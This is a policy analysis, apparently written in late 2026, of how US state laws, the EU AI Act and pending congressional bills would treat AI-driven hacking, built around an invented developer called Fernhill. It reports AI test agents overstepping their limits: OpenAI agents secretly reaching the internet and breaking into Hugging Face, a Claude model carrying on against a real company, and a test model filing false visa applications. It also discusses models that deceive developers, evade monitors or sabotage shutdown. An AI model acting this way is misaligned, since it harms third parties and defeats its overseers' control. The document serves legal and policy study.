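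California's two newer laws deal with auditors. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes SB 813 as creating independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to use these organisations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the system voluntary in its press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer still benefits from an audit because a court can consider it if someone later sues over harm, though the audit does not decide the case.

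From 2029, AB 1405 bans unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their own staff. The two laws could help supply the competent auditors that Illinois will need, but neither requires a careless developer to submit to an audit.

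None of the five state laws would require anything of Fernhill when it released its model. Its training run was half the minimum size covered by the three frontier laws, and the other two would not apply because it has not hired an auditor.

If Fernhill had used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations instead, SB 53 would require it to publish a short report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The state could not fine Fernhill under SB 53 for ignoring these duties, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. But the law would also bar Fernhill from retaliating against whistleblowers, and an employee who suffered retaliation could sue.

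Even if Fernhill also had more than $500 million in revenue, it could legally publish the weights. It would need a framework describing how it uses outside testers. As Latham & Watkins note, the company describes its own policy, so a framework that promised very little outside testing might be enough.

### Which cyberattacks the state laws count

All three frontier laws are about "catastrophic risk" and define it in nearly the same words. It is the risk of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Lost data can count as property damage, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

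A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The rule for weapons is much broader and covers a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, even if a human directs every step. A model that gives a human hacker the same level of help is not covered.

This excludes much of the danger from permissive release. Suppose a criminal gang downloads Fernhill's model and uses it to lock the computers of 300 hospitals, causing $2 billion in damage. If the gang picks the hospitals, watches the agents and decides when to demand payment, a developer could argue that the attack had meaningful human supervision. The state could reply that a few approvals are not meaningful when the model does nearly all the work, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. The laws do not define "meaningful", so a court would have to decide.

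The duty to report incidents is even narrower. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. If someone stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, these laws would require the developer to report the theft only if it led to death or bodily injury.

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Only this kind might have applied when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, since the agents secretly used internal software to reach the internet and share passwords. But the model's conduct must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it did not have to report the incident to the state.

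### How well the thresholds work

A developer can estimate how much computing a training run will need before starting it. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses at each step by the number of text fragments it trains on, then by six. If Fernhill's model used 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion fragments, the estimate would be 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.1 × 10¹³), or about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

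The rule of thumb undercounts because all three states also include later training, such as reinforcement learning, and any training the developer adds to an earlier model. A company therefore can't stay below 10²⁶ by splitting one large run into several stages.

The more serious problem is that developers can now train capable models without crossing that threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better methods, and said outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high.

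If Anthropic counted operations the way the states do, most of its 2026 models are not "frontier models" under state law. The company probably still qualifies as a large frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough and its revenue is far above $500 million. But the laws require the framework, risk summaries and incident reports only for models above the threshold. Anthropic could leave a model that is among its best at hacking out of all three without breaking these laws. It does publish safety reports on its models, but a less careful company could use the same gap to withhold such reports.

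A newcomer can avoid SB 53's requirements even more easily. If Fernhill never trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, it never becomes a frontier developer under the law, however capable its models are. Kaplan's statement makes a company with capable models below that threshold much more plausible than it would have seemed when California passed SB 53 in September 2025.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027.

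Under the law, the department should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before it trains or releases a model. These criteria favour a measure such as training compute over a direct test of hacking ability, since nobody knows how well a model can hack until it exists. But Kaplan's remark about outside estimates suggests that compute is harder to verify than it looks, at least without access to a company's records.

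California could lower its compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the figure in Anthropic's proposal for a federal law. The law would then cover Fernhill's model, but Fernhill would still have only the basic duties and face no fines unless the legislature also changed the revenue test. Lowering both thresholds would extend the law to more small companies, including many whose models are harmless. It might be better to use a low compute threshold to trigger a quick test for dangerous abilities, and to impose the expensive duties only for models that fail the test.

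### The EU's wider reach

The EU's AI Act already uses the lower figure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It sets no minimum revenue. CMS notes that the Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities, so the designation can cover a small but dangerous model.

Fernhill's model is five times over the threshold. The Act covers models that companies supply free of charge, so it would still apply if Fernhill gave the weights away in Europe. The Act's lighter rules for open-source models do not extend to those with systemic risk. Fernhill could argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, but this would be hard to do because the Act's introductory text names offensive cyber capabilities as an example of the risks companies should consider.

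So Fernhill would have to notify the Commission and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It would also have to assess and reduce the risks to Europe, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't strictly require outside evaluators, but the voluntary Code of Practice generally expects them. According to CMS, companies that sign the code must also complete their risk assessment two weeks before putting a model on the EU market, and may release it there only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

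The fines are serious for a small company. The Act limits them to 3 per cent of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Fernhill's revenue is only $2.4 million, so the €15 million limit applies, which is roughly a fifth of its annual revenue. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

The Commission gained its power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply to new models. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There appears to be no public record of a fine so far.

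There were signs before August that the Commission would move slowly. CMS expected caution and cited Politico's reporting that the EU had been largely left out of discussions about Claude Mythos Preview. It was also unclear whether the Commission's AI Office had been able to use the model, and a regulator that can't examine a model will find it hard to prove that the developer misjudged the risk.

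The Act is also weaker on careless testing than on careless release. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. An accident like OpenAI's does not fit neatly as either exempt testing or real-world testing, because the company meant to test its models in isolation but they ended up in somebody else's servers. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, but a company that has not signed could rely on the exemption.

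### Computer-crime law when nobody intended the crime

Breaking into computers is a crime regardless of the intruder's revenue or how much compute they used to train a model. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. If Fernhill's managers told their model to break into a rival's computers, they would be as guilty as if they had typed the commands themselves.

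Fernhill does not enter anyone's computer by publishing its model's weights, and helping someone else commit a crime generally requires an intention to help. A prosecutor could not win a conviction just by proving that Fernhill should have expected criminals to download the model.

This law is hardest to apply to the break-ins during tests. OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to attack a test program, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted them to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor can't charge a model, because it is not a legal person. It is also far from clear that information a model has counts as its company's knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and carried on, but none of Anthropic's staff knew that at the time.

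It would be hard to prosecute a careless developer for recklessness under the federal act, which punishes people who recklessly damage a computer only if they accessed it intentionally. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's state of mind changed when staff learned on 27 June that agents were scanning the company's research network and let the run continue. But the activity staff knew about at that point was in OpenAI's own systems.

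Civil claims face related problems. The federal act lets victims sue, but not for negligent software design, which fairly describes much of what went wrong at OpenAI. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act also lets the owners of computers and data sue.

A class action against OpenAI in San Francisco relies on that statute. Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it over the Hugging Face breach. They also argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense.

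Duball's account links this second argument to SB 53, but the relevant rule is instead in another California law, AB 316. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 removes one defence, but the plaintiffs still have to prove their case. Most offences in the Californian statute require someone to act "knowingly". The plaintiffs' best evidence is probably the series of alarms OpenAI received before the breach and its decision to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI can answer that by then it had fixed the problems it knew about.

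In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim would not have to prove intent, only that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take enough care. But courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and a hacked company's losses are mostly financial, such as staff time, investigators' fees and lost business. Victims who have no contract with the developer could struggle to recover much.

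SB 53 avoids the problem of intent. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human", so nobody has to establish what the model or its developer intended. A legislature could use the same wording in a law on hacking and make developers responsible for intrusions by models under their control. Such a law would fit the summer's break-ins much better than a statute about intentional access, and it would apply to damage far below a billion dollars.

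### What the US government has done without Congress

Since June 2026 the federal government has intervened in three ways, with very different legal force.

The most forceful measure was the June export control that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such controls usually rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A wilful violation of the act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The department can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction.

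Those penalties are much heavier than any in the state laws, but they depend far more on who gets a model than on how careful its developer is. A company could skip every safety test and still comply by selling only to Americans. Export rules also generally exempt technology that its owner has published for anyone to use. Fernhill could therefore release its model worldwide in circumstances where Anthropic would need a licence to serve one customer abroad. The Commerce Department could try to close this gap, but it would have to act before the weights were public.

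Testing before release has a weaker basis. Latham & Watkins report that President Trump signed an executive order in June setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. LaCasse reported in September that the White House had still not published the details of its August framework for that review. By then, more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had asked for the details, and the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

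An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't by itself force a private company to hand over a model. No penalty for refusing is publicly known. The public also doesn't know what happens when a model does badly, for example whether officials can ask for a delay or only share their findings with the developer. The government can pressure a company that wants federal contracts or licences, but Fernhill needs neither. As a small company, it may not know what the framework contains.

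The third intervention was an order to report incidents. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department about the false visa applications that one of its test models had submitted. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded the next day by requiring all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm, which they said was "not optional".

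This is the broadest American rule on the subject. It has no threshold for compute, revenue or damage, so it would cover Fernhill, as well as break-ins far too small for the state laws. But the officials cited no statute that lets them impose it, and they named no penalty. They referred instead to national security and to the memorandum that the leading developers, but not Fernhill, signed at the White House in September. They also did not define an incident. Fernhill would rarely have much to report in any case, because it can't see what people do with the copies they download.

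Officials might still be able to enforce the mandate indirectly. Andrew Ferguson, a co-chair of the force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission might have a case against a developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then concealed one. Fernhill has promised nothing, so it would be safer from such a case than a company that signed the accord and then failed to keep it.

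## What would the bills before the US Congress change?

Fernhill, the invented developer, could give away a model that hacks as well as the best closed ones without breaking any American law written for AI companies. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that might stop it or at least hold it liable, but none had become law by early December 2026. The bills differ mainly in the powers they would create. Some would let officials order a shutdown or demand a report, others would require evaluators to review a model before its release, and a few would help victims and prosecutors take the developer to court.

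### Shutdown orders

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut their models down. A company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off a single suspicious account, or end access for everyone. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. They had drafted it before the public knew about the breach, since the text is dated 13 July.

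The bill covers companies that host an AI system for others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at rental prices. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the detailed rules. It would also update the definitions every year, taking into account a model's hacking ability and how its developer makes the weights available. These updates could extend the bill to smaller companies.

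The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. They would also include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because a model would have to do something, not just have a dangerous ability, before the department could issue an order.

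The fines are far higher than those in any state law. A company could owe up to $2 million for each day it breaks the rules, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The company could appeal, but asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order.

The bill might not cover the July break-ins, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would still have had a good argument for the exemption.

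Fernhill escapes the bill because it earns only $80 million, and even a covered company could switch off only the copies it runs itself.

### Reports within seven days

Moran also sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would require developers to report dangerous events and abilities to the Commerce Department within seven days. He introduced it on 25 June, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover. The bill sets no minimum for revenue or training compute, and the department would have to give particular weight to what a model can do, so the bill could well cover Fernhill.

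This bill would require developers to report a model that could materially speed up attacks on widely used software or critical infrastructure, even if nobody had misused it. Unlike the state laws, it would also require them to report a theft of model weights whether or not anyone was hurt. They would also have to report near misses, where only luck or an outsider's action prevented serious harm.

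If the bill had been law and covered unreleased models, OpenAI would probably have had to file a report before its agents reached Hugging Face. Staff traced suspicious scanning to test agents on 27 June, which would have set the deadline at 4 July, a week before the breach began. The bill exempts behaviour that a test is designed to provoke, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit a particular program, not whether they would move around OpenAI's own network. A report would not have ended the test, but it would have alerted officials, who might have asked why the test was continuing.

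Companies may hesitate to report incidents if prosecutors could use the reports against them. The bill would therefore prevent anyone from using a report in court against the company that filed it, and governments from using it to regulate or punish that company. Officials could still act on the report to prevent harm, and victims could sue with evidence they found elsewhere. These protections would remove one reason not to report. The bill would do less to encourage companies to look for incidents, because the seven days to report start only once a developer knows of an incident or reasonably believes one has happened.

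A company that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million for each day of the violation. Fernhill could avoid the fine by describing its model's hacking ability to the department. It could then publish the weights, because the bill gives the department no power to stop a release.

### Outside evaluators and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would require AI developers to have risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House in July 2026.

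The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. The July bill would therefore not cover Fernhill's model. It might also not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, which Anthropic trained with fewer operations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) improves on the state laws by defining what is dangerous more broadly. It keeps their threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but lists cyber weapons together with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A model that gives substantial help to a human hacker could therefore count, whereas the state laws count a hack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight.

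*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for an incident report require no harm. In the state laws, three of the four do require harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. The bill would also create a public register of large developers, and Congress's auditors would check each year whether the firms that audit AI companies were still independent of those companies.

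According to PolicyRisk, which summarises pending bills, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after about 45 days. A final order could last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The power over internal use is valuable because a developer could attack others, or lose control of a test, with a model it had not released.

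Trahan revised the bill in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department, rely on independent organisations for evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They consider it the least prescriptive of three serious bills on frontier AI because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Evaluators would therefore have a lot of discretion over how much risk is acceptable.

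### Government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. They had not formally introduced it by early December.

The evaluators would test frontier models before a company released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues judge this bill the strongest of the three.

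Of all the proposals, placing outside evaluators in AI companies has the best chance of detecting a deliberate attack, because an evaluator on site might notice a model doing something it should not. A determined executive could still hide a small operation, and evaluators who spend years at one company may become too friendly with it, but having them there is better than having no outsider at all.

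The draft would also address careless testing by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would therefore not have had to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack it.

Another part would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or what they put into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Unlike voluntary restraint, these limits would also apply to a company's American rivals.

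Most of these measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law. If the president signed it in March 2027, the embedded evaluators might not begin work until September 2028. If capabilities grew at the rates AISI has estimated, models would by then manage hacking tasks five to fourteen times as long as they could when the bill was signed, and open-weight models would have had time to far surpass today's best models.

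The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, which covers the worst cases, but officials will find it hard to justify stopping a model they have not tested. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and a rushed standard could do harm. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with simpler duties, such as reporting incidents and storing model weights securely, which need no new federal inspectors.

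### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in early December. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for independent monitors inside AI companies and for a law requiring them at every company.

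A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to satisfy the regulator before releasing a model. Under an emergency power, the government has to show that a model is dangerous, and the release goes ahead if officials are slow or unsure. Licensing has a big advantage for open-weight models, because an order issued a day after publication comes too late. But it delays every covered model, including the many that would have turned out to be safe.

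Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the review that the Trump administration already carries out. That would matter a good deal, because the existing review is officially voluntary and Fernhill could ignore it. A licensing law would bind Fernhill, provided the law counted its model as advanced.

Licensing would do less to prevent careless testing. Most of the damage in 2026 came from models that no customer had yet used, so a rule that applies at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

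Before any of these bills, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) proposed a secure federal testing programme, largely to give Congress evidence for later rules. The newer bills would also have officials act on the test results.

### Liability when an agent hacks

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable under computer-crime law for hacking by those agents, in both civil suits and criminal cases. Graham (2026) reported the bill in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October, the day after Hawley held a hearing on "rogue" agents.

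According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It has separate tests for the two groups:

- *Operators* would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- *Developers* would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

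The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

The test for developers would close the largest gap in current law, which is that prosecutors must prove intent. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also raised this problem at the hearing. Under the bill, a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI knew its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability, so the case would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. The alarms it had received in May and June would be strong evidence that they were not.

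"Reasonable" is a vague word in a criminal statute, and imprisoning people for something they merely should have known is severe. A different bill might make the word more precise. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House in September. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish standards and guidelines for securing agents. A court could then compare a developer's precautions with those standards.

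The Hawley-Murphy tests do not depend on a company's size or training compute, so they might apply to Fernhill. Fernhill should have known what its model could do, and it published the weights without any protection that users could not remove. It could argue that it released a model, not an agent, and that the criminals who added the tools were the agent's developers. A judge might have to decide that question in the first big case. The bill's criminal provisions could not apply to the 2026 break-ins, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive punishment.

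Trahan has also proposed another liability bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Victims of hacking are usually third parties, since they have no contract with the company whose model was used in the attack.

### How the bills treat Fernhill and the three routes to harm

| Bill | Deliberate attack by a developer | Permissive release | Careless testing | Fernhill |
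|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Little effect, since it concerns behaviour nobody intended | Can cut off hosted users, but not downloaded copies | Excludes structured testing | Exempt, because it earns too little |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developer must report the model's hacking ability | Same report, with no power to stop a release | Covers most escapes from a test | Probably has to report, but may still publish |
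| FRONTIER Act | Emergency limits on internal use | Emergency order if the risk is imminent | Outside evaluation and fast incident reports | Below the compute threshold in the July text |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators on site might notice | Tests first, and a possible block | Tests before internal use, and liability to victims | Could be stopped, if its model counts as frontier |
| MONITOR Act | Little effect unless the model needs approval for release | Needs approval first | Little effect on unreleased models | Needs approval, if its model counts as advanced |
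| AI Agent Accountability Act | Criminal and civil liability | Liability if precautions were unreasonable | Liability if precautions were unreasonable | Could face a case after an attack |

Only the SAFE and MONITOR bills could realistically stop Fernhill before it publishes, and to do so each would have to define a frontier or advanced model by its abilities, or by a lower compute threshold than the states use. The liability bill could punish Fernhill later, but a company with $80 million in revenue could not pay for the damage from a billion-dollar attack. The bills would work better together, because officials could learn from an incident report that a dangerous model exists and then use a power to block its release.

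### The talks that stalled

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have been trying to write their own bill, according to a September Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, but companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

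A duty of care would be more flexible than a list of rules, because it would still apply when the technology changed. It could also apply to a developer that had fully followed its own framework, if the framework was too weak. But companies would not know exactly what the duty required until regulators or courts told them, which could take years.

The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The senators also had not settled how much power the government should have. The bill might not have done much about hacking, since Cruz described the talks as about biological and nuclear threats.

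The senators had not published the text of their bill by mid-September. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, and then said the committee might hold one in the autumn. Hashim and colleagues did not include the senators' bill in their December count of serious frontier AI bills.

On 29 September, the day companies signed the White House accord, Cruz also blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board and provided for access to new models 45 days before their release. That is longer than outside testers should need for most risks under the EU's Code of Practice, and three times as long as Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. If software makers had also been given access, they could have used that time to look for flaws in their products.

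### Should federal law be a floor or a ceiling?

For most of 2026, the main obstacle to a federal law was how it would affect state laws. Through preemption, a federal law can set a *ceiling*, which bars states from requiring more. If it sets only a *floor*, states can add stricter rules.

A federal ceiling would stop states from setting stricter rules than Congress does. Its supporters argue that a company cannot easily follow fifty different sets of rules. Most supporters of safety rules want a federal floor, which states could exceed, because states have acted while Congress has not. A ceiling could lock in weak federal rules as models become more dangerous.

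Republican support originally depended on preemption. LawAI recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill overriding state AI laws before persuading Trahan, who said the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos had prompted her decision. Their June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

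Their FRONTIER Act in July was narrower. According to PolicyRisk, it would have stopped states from creating new duties for developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover these three areas, so the bill would have prevented the states from improving those laws. States could have kept their general laws, including consumer protection and criminal law.

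The senators' September draft would also have overridden state laws. By December, none of the three main frontier bills would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call the change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

Because of the shift, Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that a Republican will sometimes back a strong bill without preemption, but such a bill would need many more votes to pass the House.

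The complaint about conflicting state rules is weaker for frontier AI than for many other subjects. The three state laws are so alike that a company can satisfy all of them by following the strictest. That would change if a dozen more states wrote laws with different definitions.

If a federal law overrode state rules immediately but delayed its own duties for 18 months, developers would have fewer obligations during that time than they have now. Any bill that revives preemption should at least keep state laws in force until the federal duties take effect.

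### What the White House, developers and campaigners want

The White House opposes new regulation and has relied on voluntary agreements and executive orders. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party. Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

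Anthropic has gone further than other developers in proposing a law, though its draft lost it some allies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the confidential draft, which the company had shown to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set by the state laws. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also have preempted some state laws.

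In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. That is plausible, because officials now have broad but uncertain powers, such as the export controls they used in June, and a company could argue that a narrow new statute had replaced them. However, the draft's test for blocking a model was close to the one in July's FRONTIER Act, which also required an imminent risk on that scale.

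That test is badly suited to hacking. Officials might know that a model can break into hospital networks but be unable to show that a particular billion-dollar attack is imminent. By the time they could, the model's weights might already be public.

Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had publicly supported since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company promised changes. The episode is a good reason to judge a developer's support for regulation by the text it proposes. It also suggests that campaigners have some influence over a company that values its reputation for safety.

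According to the Taiwanese report by 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have also urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubted that they help defenders on balance. A licensing law like the MONITOR Act would not ban open models outright, but it could in effect ban the most capable ones if the regulator refused to approve any model that its developer could not recall.

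The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) reports that over 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement in August asking the federal government to help build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. Their employers might resist such limits, but they will find it harder to argue that only outsiders with no technical knowledge want them.

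### What may change in January 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and restart the committee process. This will have little effect on the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft, but the older bills will lose any progress they have made.

Democrats then take control of Congress and will choose the committee chairs, so Cruz will no longer decide whether the Senate Commerce Committee considers an AI bill. Trahan, Jacobs, Beyer, Lieu and Schiff will be in the majority. Preemption will probably be harder to pass, since mainly Republicans have demanded it.

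Whoever controls the agenda still needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster on most bills, and the president can veto them, so strict rules will need a good deal of Republican support. Some Republicans may be willing. Hawley wants liability, and Moran has argued that the party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Incident reporting and liability for hacking therefore look easier to pass than licensing, although licensing would do more to stop a developer like Fernhill.

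The new majority can investigate sooner, because committee chairs can call witnesses and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. They could demand the unpublished August framework, or ask Google why it did not disclose its models' break-ins until a newspaper contacted it.

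## Can lawmakers reach foreign developers and models already released?

Congress could subpoena Google about break-ins by its models, but it would have little hope of making Moonshot, a Beijing company, comply. A government can fine, inspect or prosecute a company that has staff or money within its borders. To act against other companies, it needs another government's help, and China has little reason to provide it.

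Published weights are an even harder problem. If a court ordered Fernhill to take down its model the day after release, Fernhill could comply within the hour, but everyone who had already downloaded the model would still have a working copy. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), government bodies have recognised limits on open release as one of the strongest possible safeguards but have no clear procedure for imposing them.

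### Market access

A country can make its safety rules a condition of doing business there. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer whose model poses a systemic risk must also appoint a representative in the EU to deal with regulators. If Moonshot ignored these duties, the Commission could order it to restrict or withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro in Europe.

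This threat works on companies that want European customers, but it had little effect on Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of more than €90 million between 2022 and 2024. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that European law did not apply to it. The Dutch authority complained that the earlier fines had not changed Clearview's behaviour.

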